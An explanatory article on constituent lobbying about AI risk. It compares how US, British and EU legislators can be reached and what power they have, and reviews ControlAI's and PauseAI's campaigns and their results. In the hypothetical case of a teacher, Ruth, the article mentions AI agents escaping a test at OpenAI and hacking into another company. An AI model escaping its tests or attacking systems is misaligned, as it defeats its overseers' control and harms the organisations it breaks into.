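# Constituent lobbying on AI risk in parliamentary systems and in the US Congress

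## How a voter's meeting with a legislator can affect AI law

In constituent lobbying, people write to, telephone or meet the legislator who represents their area and ask them to do something, such as vote for a bill, question a minister or speak in a debate. Voters have long lobbied about hospitals, wars and roads. Since about 2023, a small number have lobbied about advanced AI because they fear that companies will build systems people cannot control, and they usually want a law. How much a sympathetic legislator can do depends heavily on the legislature, because members of the US Congress, the British Parliament and the European Parliament have quite different powers over what becomes law.

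Accounts of these campaigns often do not distinguish volunteer meetings from paid briefings. In a volunteer meeting, unpaid citizens, usually constituents, meet a legislator or the legislator's staff. In a paid briefing, an employee of a campaign group explains the issue to a legislator, who need not be the employee's own representative. The best-documented AI campaign at Westminster has relied mostly on paid briefings, so its results are weak evidence about what a volunteer can expect.

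### The campaign groups and what they ask for

That campaign belongs to ControlAI, a London group with paid staff. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads its push among British politicians, according to Fortune (2026). In the British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, the group asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". With the help of parliamentary lawyers it has also written a complete draft bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office and offers to any legislator willing to introduce it. Abroad it asks for more. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany calls for an international agreement, with verification, to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. (The German text names Canada as the country that should negotiate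 this, presumably a leftover from a Canadian version.)

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies on volunteers in national chapters. It wants governments to agree to halt training of the most powerful systems until developers know how to make them safe. Some campaigners and legislators also want liability rules that make developers pay when their systems injure people or damage property.

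A single legislature can meet some of these demands itself, by passing a liability law or imposing tests on companies that sell in its market. A worldwide pause or ban needs a treaty, which ministers or presidents negotiate, so a legislator who favours one can do little except press them to act.

### What ControlAI's numbers measure

ControlAI has published more about its meetings than most campaigns do. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with only their staff. Two members of the ControlAI team attended most of them. MPs made up 42% of the sample, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. The remaining 35% were peers, who sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents, so no meeting with them could count as constituent lobbying. ControlAI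 says it has now briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany.

Volunteers also took part in ControlAI's campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in evidence-based charity, distinguishes the staff briefings from the online tools that let any citizen contact politicians or journalists. By 5 May 2026, about a year and a half into the campaign, ControlAI reported 125 signatories to its British statement, which it credited partly to thousands of messages from the public. That is plausible, but ControlAI has an interest in telling its supporters that their emails work. The messages and the briefings also went to the same legislators over the same months, so these figures can't show how many signatures the briefings alone would have won.

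Fewer than half of the names on ControlAI's public list in May 2026 belonged to MPs. The others were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Members of those three legislatures have no vote on bills at Westminster.

### Four steps from a meeting to a decision

A meeting affects the law only if four things happen in turn:

1. The office grants contact.
2. The voter persuades the legislator.
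3. The legislator acts in public.
4. The act changes a decision.

In an invented case, Ruth, a chemistry teacher in Lancashire, reads that AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and hacked into another company. She writes to her MP to ask for a law requiring that independent experts test the most powerful models before release.

Ruth's request may not lead to a meeting. The office may assume her email is part of a mass campaign and send a standard reply, or the MP's diary may be full for two months. If the address she gave is in a neighbouring constituency, staff will refer her to that constituency's MP, since British MPs by convention deal only with their own constituents.

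Suppose Ruth gets twenty minutes with her MP. The MP may listen kindly and remain unconvinced, or accept that the risk is real and still rank it well below the local hospital. Either failure is hard for Ruth to notice, because politicians are polite to voters and a courteous meeting feels much like a successful one. Volunteers who report that a meeting "went well" usually know only that the office agreed to meet them.

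An MP who comes to agree with her may still keep quiet. A minister cannot publicly contradict government policy and stay a minister, and an ambitious backbencher (an MP who is neither a minister nor an opposition spokesperson) may not want to irritate the people who hand out promotions. Some public acts also take much more effort than others. Adding a name to a campaign statement takes a minute, while a speech, a question to a minister or a bill takes time and favours that the MP could have used for something else.

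Finally, Ruth's MP may speak up without changing anything. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a real Labour MP and one of ControlAI's signatories, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which is about as far as a backbencher can go. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government would not support the bill, which made it unlikely to become law. Ministers left room for narrower measures against risks to national security. If they eventually take such measures, it will probably be hard to tell whether Sobel's bill contributed.

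A request has to get through all four steps, so if each step had an even chance, one request in sixteen would succeed. The real figure for a new law is surely far lower, because the chance at the last step is much less than even. But Ruth is not the only person writing, and a "decision" can be smaller than a law, such as an amendment, a government review or extra money for a testing body.

### Who makes law in Washington, London and Brussels

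In the United States, voters elect the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate separately, and the president does not sit in Congress or depend on its support to stay in office. A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate before the Senate can vote on them. Any member can introduce a bill on any subject, and members introduce well over ten thousand in each two-year Congress, of which a few hundred at most become law. A voter who persuades a senator can therefore get a bill introduced quite quickly, but it will most likely expire in committee.

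In a British general election, voters choose only their local MP. The party that can command a majority of MPs in the House of Commons then forms the government, and its leader becomes prime minister. Ministers keep their seats in Parliament and decide how the Commons spends most of its time. Party managers called whips tell MPs how to vote, and ministers can normally count on their own party's support. A bill almost always passes if the government wants it and fails if the government opposes it. The House of Lords can amend or delay a bill but cannot usually stop it, and the monarch's assent is a formality. Ruth's MP therefore has little effect by voting alone. She needs an MP who can help change a minister's mind, and if that happens, the law may follow within a year or so.

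Three institutions make European Union law. The Commission, the EU's executive, has one member from each of the 27 countries, and in almost every field only it can propose a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, can each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text. A member of the European Parliament (MEP) therefore usually cannot introduce the law that a constituent wants, but may be able to make large changes to one the Commission has proposed. Voters can also lobby their national government. The German government, for example, votes in the Council, so a German voter can try to influence an EU law through it.

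The resident figures in the table are based on population estimates for about 2025. Each is the population divided by the number of seats, except in the Senate row, which gives the population of a whole state because both senators represent everyone in the state.

| | Members | Residents per member | How members get their seats | Who may introduce a law | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
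| US House of Representatives | 435 | About 780,000 | Voters in each district elect one, every two years | Any representative | A House majority, the Senate, or the president unless two-thirds of both chambers override the veto |
| US Senate | 100 | About 6.8 million in an average state, from under 600,000 (Wyoming) to over 39 million (California) | Voters in each state elect two, for six-year terms | Any senator, except on taxes, where bills start in the House | 41 senators, by refusing to end debate on most bills; the House; or the president, as above |
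| House of Commons | 650 | About 107,000 | Voters in each constituency elect one, at least every five years or so | Ministers; other MPs in the little time set aside for them | A majority of MPs, which in practice means the government |
| House of Lords | No fixed number; more than 700 | None: peers represent no area | The monarch appoints nearly all for life on the prime minister's advice; 26 are bishops | Any peer | The Commons can reject a bill from the Lords; the Lords can delay most Commons bills by about a year |
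| European Parliament | 720 | About 625,000 on average, from about 95,000 (Malta) to 870,000 (Germany) | Voters in each country elect its MEPs every five years, mostly from party lists | The Commission, in almost all cases; MEPs can only ask it to | A majority of MEPs, or in the Council at least four governments with over 35% of the EU's population |

A British MP serves about a seventh as many residents as a US representative, so a British voter should find it easier to get a meeting. This difference helps only with access, though. A US representative has more freedom than an MP to act on what the voter said, and how much legislators gain at elections by listening is a separate question.

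### The state of AI law in December 2026

The EU has a general law on AI in force, but the US and Britain do not. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026.

Britain has no law on the most powerful models. Labour promised one in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had introduced no such bill by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Ministers had taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make some AI safety rules, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published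 a long list of gaps in British law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include weak rules on liability and the lack of any legal right for the state to examine models or power to stop dangerous work.

The government has so far preferred diplomacy. On 30 November, in a statement that the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for urgent international agreement on keeping AI under human control. At home, he promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on services such as energy and water. Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected what the invented Ruth wants. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that a British law could leave the country without access to the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not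 something any one country could pass'*). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

The United States still has a patchwork of state AI laws and no general federal one. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. They included Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley's safety bill. Neither had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. A draft by one Republican and one Democratic representative would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

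After the elections of November 2026, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think that a federal standard could follow. But President Trump prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, points out that any bill will have to survive a veto. A strict AI law that Trump opposed would need the votes of two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

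## How electoral rules tie legislators to local voters

Most people vote for a party, but some also vote for or against the person on the ballot, perhaps because she sorted out their mother's pension. Political scientists use the term "personal vote" for the support a politician wins as an individual rather than as a party's candidate. Legislators who depend on it have a selfish reason to answer letters from local people, while others answer from a sense of duty or because the subject interests them.

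### The personal vote in Britain and the United States

In *The Personal Vote* (1987), Cain, Ferejohn and Fiorina argued that legislators in Britain and the United States help constituents with their problems largely because it wins votes, especially in closely contested seats. Their larger point was that this help can weaken party leaders. A representative who has earned enough gratitude to survive a year in which her party is unpopular has less to fear from its leaders, and can vote against them when it suits her district. If most members are that secure, no leader can promise that a programme will pass. They thought such systems tend towards inconsistency and stalemate. They saw the United States as the mature case and Britain as beginning to move in the same direction, with backbenchers becoming more independent and asking for more staff.

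Nearly forty years later, the British personal vote is still small. In *The Professor Will See You Now*, a column written for the Westminster magazine The House before Labour took office in 2024, Cowley put the advantage of being the sitting MP at about two percentage points for most Labour and Conservative members, and somewhat more for those defending a seat for the first time. Where 45,000 people vote, two points are 900 votes, which can decide a close contest.

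MPs don't seem to earn those votes by how they vote in Parliament. Brexit was a strong test of this, since the issue was prominent and many MPs disagreed with their own voters. Yet Hanretty, Mellon and English, in *Members of Parliament are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances*, found that voters punished MPs very little. By Cowley's account of their study, just four MPs lost their seats in 2017 because of their position on Brexit, and MPs expected the effect to be about that small. Cowley and a co-author also found that MPs who rebelled against their party did no better or worse for it in any general election from 1997 to 2019, even though voters tell pollsters that they like independent-minded MPs.

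If only four MPs lost their seats over Brexit, almost certainly none will lose theirs over a position on testing AI models. Ruth, the hypothetical chemistry teacher, therefore can't credibly threaten her MP with lost votes, but her MP also risks little with voters by publicly agreeing with her.

According to *Party, constituency, and representation* (2003), British MPs in marginal seats took more extreme positions than those in safe ones. They seemed to respond to the threat of defeat by proving their loyalty to local party members, whose help they need at elections, rather than by moving towards the average voter. If that still holds, a volunteer who lobbies an MP about AI risk and also knocks on doors for the MP's party probably has more influence than a stranger with the same opinion.

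### Which electoral systems reward a personal reputation

Carey and Shugart (1995), in *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote*, tried to rank all electoral systems by how much a politician gains from being known and liked personally. They assumed that politicians want to be re-elected, and scored each system from 0 to 2 on three features:

- Ballot control: do party leaders decide who stands under the party's name, and in what order?
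- Vote pooling: does a vote for one candidate also help the rest of the party?
- Type of vote: does the voter choose only a party, support several candidates, or give a single vote to one candidate or faction?

Three features with three scores each give 27 combinations. Carey and Shugart threw out 14 as contradictory or implausible and ranked the remaining 13. The table gives the rank of several kinds of legislator, from 1 (the weakest incentive to seek a personal vote) to 13 (the strongest). The rows for MEPs apply the scheme to the current rules for European elections.

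| | Place out of 13 | Who decides which candidates carry the party's name | What voters can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs from France or Spain | 1 | The party, which also fixes their order | Choose a party |
| British MPs | 1 | The party | Choose between parties with one candidate each |
| MEPs from Italy | 3 | The party | Choose a party and mark up to three of its candidates |
| MEPs from Ireland or Malta | 4 | The party | Rank candidates from any party |
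| MEPs from Poland | 5 | The party | Choose one candidate, whose votes also count for the party |
| Members of the US Congress | 10 | Voters, in a primary election | Vote in the primary and again in the general election |

Primaries account for most of the difference between Congress and the parliaments. In nearly every state, a candidate for Congress first has to win a vote among the party's supporters or a wider group of voters. Party leaders can't keep a representative off the ballot for repeatedly defying them, whereas a British party can refuse to let a sitting MP stand for it again. Carey and Shugart also expected personal reputations to count for less in any parliamentary system, because members of a governing party have to vote together to keep their government in office.

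British MPs are known for helping constituents, yet they share the bottom place with candidates on French party lists. The two groups differ in the number of seats per district. When a party presents a fixed list, each name matters less as the list gets longer, so the party's only candidate in a British constituency has much more reason to be well known than the thirtieth of 81 names in France. The effect reverses where candidates of the same party compete with each other for votes, because a larger district gives each candidate more rivals to stand out from.

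Carey and Shugart worked out this order by reasoning and said only rigorous testing could settle it. They also left out many things that affect how politicians behave, such as habit and conscience.

### How candidates become MEPs

EU law requires every member state to elect its MEPs by proportional representation. All except Ireland and Malta use list proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes and fill them from lists of candidates. In six countries the lists are closed, so voters can't change the order of the names. Gulf News' *European elections 2024* names Germany, France and Spain among them, and the others are Hungary, Portugal and Romania. These six elect 313 of the 720 MEPs.

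If a French party expects to win ten seats in the European Parliament, its fourth candidate will be elected and its thirtieth will not, whatever voters in Lyon think of them. Both candidates' prospects depend on who drew up the list. Table.Media's *European elections* (2024) reports that only five of the 27 member states require parties to elect their candidates in party or delegate assemblies. In the other 22, a party's inner circle chooses the candidates, and usually the leader does so directly. An MEP in one of those countries who wants another term therefore has reason to put the leader's approval first.

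Nineteen countries, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, let voters mark a preference for one or more candidates. This weakens the party's control, but the party still decides who is on the list. In some of these countries, a candidate also needs a large number of personal votes to overtake someone the party placed higher.

A candidate's personal vote does not have to be local. In most EU member states, the whole country is a single constituency for European elections (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023), so an MEP can win preference votes anywhere in it. Carey and Shugart point out that national fame works well in districts of this size, which is one reason film stars and athletes sometimes win seats. A cause with supporters scattered across the country could also attract enough votes to matter. A few thousand people worried about AI are too thinly spread to matter in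 most British constituencies, but in a country with open lists they could all vote for the same candidate. No AI campaign appears to have organised this in a European election.

Four countries divide their territory into constituencies for European elections. Ireland has three constituencies with four or five seats each, Italy has five, Poland has 13, and Belgium divides its voters mainly by language. Most of these constituencies are still much larger than British ones. Italy's smallest, which combines Sicily and Sardinia, has over six million residents. Belgium's German-speaking community, by contrast, has only around 80,000 people. The Electoral Reform Society's *How is the European Parliament Elected?* notes that this community elects a single MEP, so in practice the candidate with the most votes wins, as in a British constituency.

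Ireland and Malta elect their MEPs by single transferable vote. Voters rank the candidates, and a candidate who reaches a set number of votes wins a seat. Officials then transfer the winner's surplus votes, and the votes of eliminated candidates, to voters' next choices. Two candidates from the same Irish party often stand in one constituency, and each needs local voters to rank her above her colleague. That gives Irish MEPs about as strong a reason to look after local people as any in the European Parliament. Malta elects its MEPs from a single constituency, but the country has fewer residents than an average US congressional district.

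### Whether the rules change how MEPs behave

Surveys suggest that electoral rules affect how much legislators attend to local voters. David Farrell and Roger Scully questioned MEPs over several years and found that those whom voters choose by name give more weight to individual constituents than those elected from closed lists. In *Representing Europe's Citizens?*, Farrell and Awan-Scully (2007) concluded that the European Parliament had in crucial respects failed to represent citizens, even though governments kept giving it more powers, and they blamed the electoral systems that most countries use.

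MEPs sit in European groups of similar parties from different countries, and those groups usually vote as a bloc. But Simon Hix, another political scientist, found from recorded votes that when the group and an MEP's national party disagree, the MEP tends to vote with the national party. This is what one would expect, since the national party, not the European group, decides whether an MEP can stand again. Hix also found that MEPs who owed their seats to open lists, or to candidate selection by local members, were more independent of their parties. A volunteer who wants to change an MEP's vote may do better to persuade the national party, perhaps through its members at home.

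In a 2010 survey by Farrell, Hix and Scully, about 75% of MEPs reported frequent contact with ordinary voters, and about 82% considered email and other online activity crucial. But fewer than 30% of MEPs answered the survey, and those who did may also be more responsive to voters. The answers were also self-reported, so finding out how MEPs respond when a voter writes required writing to them.

### What happened when researchers emailed legislators

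*You Have Got Mail!* (De Vries, Dinas and Solaz, 2016) reports an experiment on how members of the European Parliament respond to voters. On 29 November 2013, all 766 MEPs received one short email within the same three hours. The senders were real voters from the MEP's own country, writing in their own language and under their own names, and the researchers paid them £10 each. Each voter said they were deciding how to vote in the coming European election and were worried about either social inequality or public debt, in their country or in the EU as a whole. They then asked what the MEP had done or planned to do about it. The researchers chose the version of the email at random and counted replies until 10 January, excluding automatic ones.

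Replies came from 28% of MEPs, 217 in all, and assistants wrote about a third of them. Roughly three-quarters of the MEPs from Luxembourg and Slovenia answered, compared with fewer than a quarter of those from France and Lithuania. But Luxembourg had only six MEPs and Slovenia eight, so a few conscientious people could account for the high reply rates there.

The electoral rules made no clear difference. In countries with open lists, MEPs who were standing again were about 11 percentage points more likely to reply than those who were not. That is the direction Carey and Shugart would predict, but the true effect could lie anywhere from about 4 points lower to 27 points higher. In closed-list countries, the difference was under 4 points. Replying didn't seem to help MEPs keep their seats. About two-thirds of those who stood again in 2014 won, whether or not they had answered the email.

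De Vries and colleagues concluded that MEPs who reply do so mainly from inner motives such as a sense of duty. They reasoned that an MEP seeking votes would save effort by answering only the messages that suited her, whereas MEPs answered all four versions at similar rates. The similar rates are less convincing evidence than the fact that only 14 of the 217 replies asked for the writer's vote, because an MEP seeking votes might well answer everybody when a reply takes five minutes. Every message came from a voter who claimed to be undecided, so the experiment can't show how MEPs treat people whose votes they can't win. In open-list countries there was some sign of selective replying. MEPs there were more likely to answer messages about the EU that fitted their party's views, though the economic messages showed no such pattern.

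For comparison, De Vries and colleagues say that about half of American legislators reply in similar studies. Those studies cover local and state politicians as well as members of Congress, and some involve easier requests. In one of the best known, by Daniel Butler and David Broockman, state legislators received requests for help registering to vote. Butler, Christopher Karpowitz and Jeremy Pope had real students write to legislators they could vote for, and found that offices were more responsive to requests for help than to questions about policy. Letters about AI law fall into the policy category, so the reply rate for them is probably below half.

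A British experiment makes a better comparison, because it also used real voters with questions about policy. In *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026), Bischof and colleagues report that students wrote to their own MPs in 2018 and 2019, giving their genuine views on subjects such as Brexit, student finance and immigration. According to The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* column on MPs' post, 63% of MPs sent a holding reply, which only acknowledges the letter, and 46% sent a substantive one. MPs with small majorities were no more likely to answer than those in safe seats. Whether the writer agreed with the MP's party also made little difference, though American studies have found that agreement matters.

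British MPs answered at well over one and a half times the rate of MEPs, although British seats and closed lists both come last in Carey and Shugart's ranking. A simple explanation is that a British constituent has one MP, who knows that nobody else will answer the letter, whereas each of a German voter's 96 MEPs can assume that another will. Hänni, in *Responsiveness and Democratic Accountability*, gives further reasons to expect more from legislators who each represent a single district. They have a direct mandate from local voters, who can hold them to account, and they depend less on their party.

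An earlier study, *A Field Experiment on the Effects of Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status*, found British MPs generally responsive and helpful, with some bias in whom they answered. In late 2020 researchers sent every MP two emails about the economic effects of Covid-19, this time from fictitious citizens. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet 2021) reviews the dispute that followed, in which the Speaker of the House of Commons suggested that the exercise might be a contempt of the House. When the researchers told MPs what they had done, 161 of the 650 withdrew their data. The wider project, which also covered Germany and the Netherlands, found that legislators were more likely to answer supporters of their own party, so the evenness that Bischof and colleagues report may not hold everywhere.

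None of these experiments measured whether a letter changed a legislator's mind or vote. A reply is evidence only that someone in the office read the message and thought it worth answering. Nearly all the replies from MEPs were generic or in line with the voter's view, and hardly any tried to change the voter's mind.

### PauseAI's volunteers in Brussels

PauseAI tried meeting MEPs in person. In February 2026 it brought organisers from around the world to Brussels for two days of training, and on 23 February it held a public conference inside the European Parliament. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), a volunteer named Didier Coeurnelle proposed and paid for the event after attending a similar one in London. PauseAI UK, which has paid staff, ran it for the global organisation, so the conference was not purely volunteers' work. The original announcement, PauseAI's *PauseCon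 Brussels 2025*, offered training in community building, social media strategy and digital organising, which are mostly skills for recruiting people rather than lobbying legislators.

At least four MEPs spoke at the conference: Ondřej Kolář from the Czech Republic, Saskia Bricmont from Belgium, Brando Benifei from Italy and Victor Negrescu from Romania, a vice-president of the Parliament. In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, Kolář warns that "something terrible might happen" if nobody regulates the pace of development, and Benifei calls loss of control a real threat. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, asked MEPs to support a pause in developing superintelligence. Among the MEPs' published remarks, only Bricmont's mention a moratorium. She said that momentum towards one was gathering, but did not promise to vote for it. Negrescu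 wanted a global approach. Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, had a narrower idea. According to Miller, he argued that the Act's code of practice could be extended to AI systems that companies use only internally.

About 100 people then demonstrated outside, calling on the EU to open negotiations for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI. Electoral rules probably had little effect on which MEPs took part in the conference. Kolář, Bricmont and Benifei come from countries where voters can choose individual candidates, but Negrescu was elected from a closed list. Benifei and Negrescu were also working on digital policy long before PauseAI invited them.

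Miller writes that several people who attended have since met their own MEPs. "Own" is loose here, since a French volunteer can count any of France's 81 MEPs as hers, and a British volunteer has had none since Brexit. The French volunteer can approach whichever French MEP sits on the right committee or is drafting the Parliament's position on a relevant law, while Ruth in Lancashire has only one MP. Miller doesn't say how many meetings took place, which MEPs agreed to them or what those MEPs did next. The volunteers completed the first of the four steps, access, but there is no public evidence yet that they got further.

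## Surgeries, letters and mass emails to British MPs

By convention, British MPs deal only with their own constituents, so a voter has only one MP to lobby. No law requires this, but the convention stops two MPs from working on the same problem or courting each other's voters. MPs' staff therefore need a voter's address before they do anything else. Tax Research UK (2025), a blog that offers readers a ChatGPT prompt for writing to their MPs, tells them to insert their address because an MP won't reply without it.

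The convention limits how many MPs a small campaign can reach through constituents. PauseAI UK can count on perhaps 100 volunteers to write or turn up when asked. Even if each lived in a different constituency, they could approach fewer than one in six of the 650 MPs as constituents. Only people who live in the technology secretary's constituency can approach that minister this way.

### Five ways to reach an MP

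The traditional route is the surgery, where an MP sees constituents one at a time, usually in the constituency and typically for 10 to 15 minutes each. Many MPs insist on an appointment, partly for safety after the murder of the Conservative MP Sir David Amess at a surgery in 2021. Some MPs no longer meet people face to face and offer email or a video call instead, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs*. Any constituent may use a surgery to talk about policy, but many come for help with problems such as housing or benefits. If Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, takes a slot to discuss AI, someone facing eviction may have to wait, so the office may offer Ruth a phone call at another time.

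Ruth could write a personal letter about her school and what her pupils do with chatbots. The House's column on *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate*, the experiment with students' emails, raises the possibility that some MPs took the short messages for the work of a campaign group. If so, a longer letter that only Ruth could have written might do better.

Writing on paper might also help, because so few people now do it. Almost five million items of post arrived at Westminster in 2005, according to The House. Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary Estate* (2026) gives the official figure for 2025 as 828,242, with about a quarter going to the House of Lords. The rest comes to at most 18 items a week for each MP, excluding post sent to constituency offices. Nobody seems to have tested whether MPs answer paper letters more readily than email.

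A letter can also ask the MP for something modest, such as putting a question to the responsible minister. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that MPs and peers sent the government 181,927 pieces of correspondence in 2025, almost 500 a day, and that members of the public prompted much of it. Civil servants draft the answers and ministers sign them. Ruth would probably get a statement of existing policy, which is useful mainly when the policy is unclear.

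Template emails take much less work. Visitors to ControlAI's *Write to your MP* enter a postcode, and the tool generates an email to their MP and sends it. More than 3,000 people had used it by September 2025. PauseAI UK also has an email builder, which it says takes 60 seconds.

Constituents can also ask to see their MP in Parliament, and those without an appointment can fill in a "green card". They go through airport-style security to the Central Lobby and write down their name, address and reason for coming. Staff then try to get the card to the MP, who can come out to talk. But the MP may be in a committee, away from Westminster or unwilling to meet, so a constituent may travel a long way without seeing them.

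### What happens to the mail

No one knows how much mail MPs receive. According to Lilly's *Casework Crisis*, nobody sees it as their job to collect the figures, because the system treats MPs' offices like 650 small businesses. Individual offices do keep count, and their numbers differ a lot. A member of staff told Lilly that a Labour MP's office got around 1,000 emails a month in the late 2010s, and that the office where she works now can receive double that. Mike Reader, the Labour MP for Northampton South, says in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP* that he gets over 500 a week. Another Labour MP, Terry Jermy, wrote for PoliticsHome that most MPs now get well over 200 a day, compared with 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s. Jermy's figure is at least twice Reader's and that of the staff member's current office. He was arguing that MPs need more expert caseworkers, so he may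 have had the busier offices in mind.

Staff divide these messages into casework, where a constituent needs help with a personal problem, and mail about policy and campaigns. Casework usually makes up the smaller share but takes more effort, since one case can require months of correspondence with a council or a hospital. Casework has also grown. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, told Lilly that he opened about 40 new cases a month in 2017 and now opens 150.

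Letters to MPs about AI count as campaigning rather than casework, and they compete with letters about better-known causes. mySociety's *New report* (2025) analyses 5,400 messages sent in the summer of 2025 through WriteToThem, a website for contacting elected representatives. Most messages to MPs were campaigning, while councillors mainly got casework. The leading campaign subjects included Gaza, climate policy and digital identity cards. Campaign messages came disproportionately from better-off areas, so an MP who judged local opinion by their inbox would give too much weight to the views of better-off people. WriteToThem carries only part of MPs' mail, and mySociety warns that the site's users may not be typical.

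When an office can't keep up, it generally answers people who need urgent help first. Some MPs then write individual answers to specific policy questions, and campaign emails wait. Staff sort hundreds of messages a day with folders and inbox rules, according to another article in PoliticsHome. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, describes 18 months in an MP's office where an automatic reply told constituents that answers to mass campaigns would take longer. Each campaign email took less than a minute to send, but the office needed hours to answer them all, even with a standard response.

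Offices therefore discount identical messages mostly by delaying them and answering them in bulk. Forty copies of one email still show that forty constituents cared enough to send a template, and they may force the MP to settle on a position, but the copies after the first add no new argument. No British study seems to have measured how many template emails have the effect of one personal letter.

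Some MPs resent the messages. Hansard's *Technology* (2025) records Chi Onwurah complaining in November 2025 of an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam" and messages from Russian and Chinese bots. Onwurah chaired the science and technology select committee, so she is one of the MPs AI campaigners would most like to reach. Nick Smith, answering for the body that runs the Commons, called unwanted email a known problem without an easy solution. Parliament's digital service has been working on tools to filter and prioritise MPs' mail, according to Westminster Brief.

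Chatbots are adding to the email MPs receive. One member of staff told Davey that about half of the emails reaching their office contain AI-written text, though this is one person's guess. Respondents to the 2026 survey of MPs' staff estimated that email had doubled in a year, and 64% struggled to keep up with the job, compared with under half the year before. Other public bodies have seen similar surges. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI-written claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025.

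Inbox rules that look for repeated text will miss a campaign that uses a chatbot to word every letter differently. Staff then have to read each message, and after enough of these they may stop treating original wording as a sign of effort. Turning up in person may soon be the best way for a volunteer to show effort. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to cope with most surges of this kind, but note that the quickest remedies, such as charging fees, also keep out people with a genuine need. Fees are hardly an option for MPs. Davey would rather let MPs' staff use AI to answer mass campaigns, in which case chatbots may write the replies to template emails about the dangers of AI.

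### The letter to Demis Hassabis

In 2025, PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs asking them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to test its models before deploying them, with outside evaluators where appropriate, and to be open about whether governments took part. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. About a month later, it published a short document with little about outside testing.

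PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August, asks Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models, and to disclose which government agencies and other outsiders tested each model, and when. Time magazine, which first reported the story, gave the number of signatories as 60, and the letter's page now lists 63.

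Only 14 of the 63 signatories are MPs. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The MPs include all four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru members elected in 2024, but only three of about 400 Labour MPs. If constituents' emails had been the main cause, the signatories should look more like the House of Commons. It seems more likely that MPs in small parties followed their colleagues, or that opposition MPs found it easy to criticise Google. The emails may still have brought the letter to their attention.

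The letter helped bring to light when the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, received Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had earlier declined to tell journalists whether the institute had examined the model. When Time asked about this while reporting on the letter, Google said that the institute had received the model only after its release.

PauseAI UK has since pointed out that the institute got access to Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before its release in November 2025, less than three months after the letter. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but Google had promised outside testing long before PauseAI UK wrote, and journalists were already pressing it about the missing reports. A company also has its own reasons to want government testers for a more capable model. Early access was not one of the letter's three requests,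 although Google did disclose the institute's role this time, which partly meets the third. The letter and the article in Time may have had some influence on Google, but without an account from inside the company there is no good reason to think they were the deciding factor.

PauseAI UK also gained some parliamentary contacts. Several of the MPs who signed spoke in a debate on AI safety that December, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later proposed an amendment the group had suggested.

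### The liability campaign

In its next appeal to MPs, PauseAI UK called for the government to make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable severe harm, such as a cyberattack on national infrastructure or the release of a dangerous pathogen. The group wrote an open letter to the prime minister and a policy briefing, and invited volunteers to meet their MPs in Parliament on 23 June 2026. It set aside three hours for meetings and green cards. The event page showed 12 people registered.

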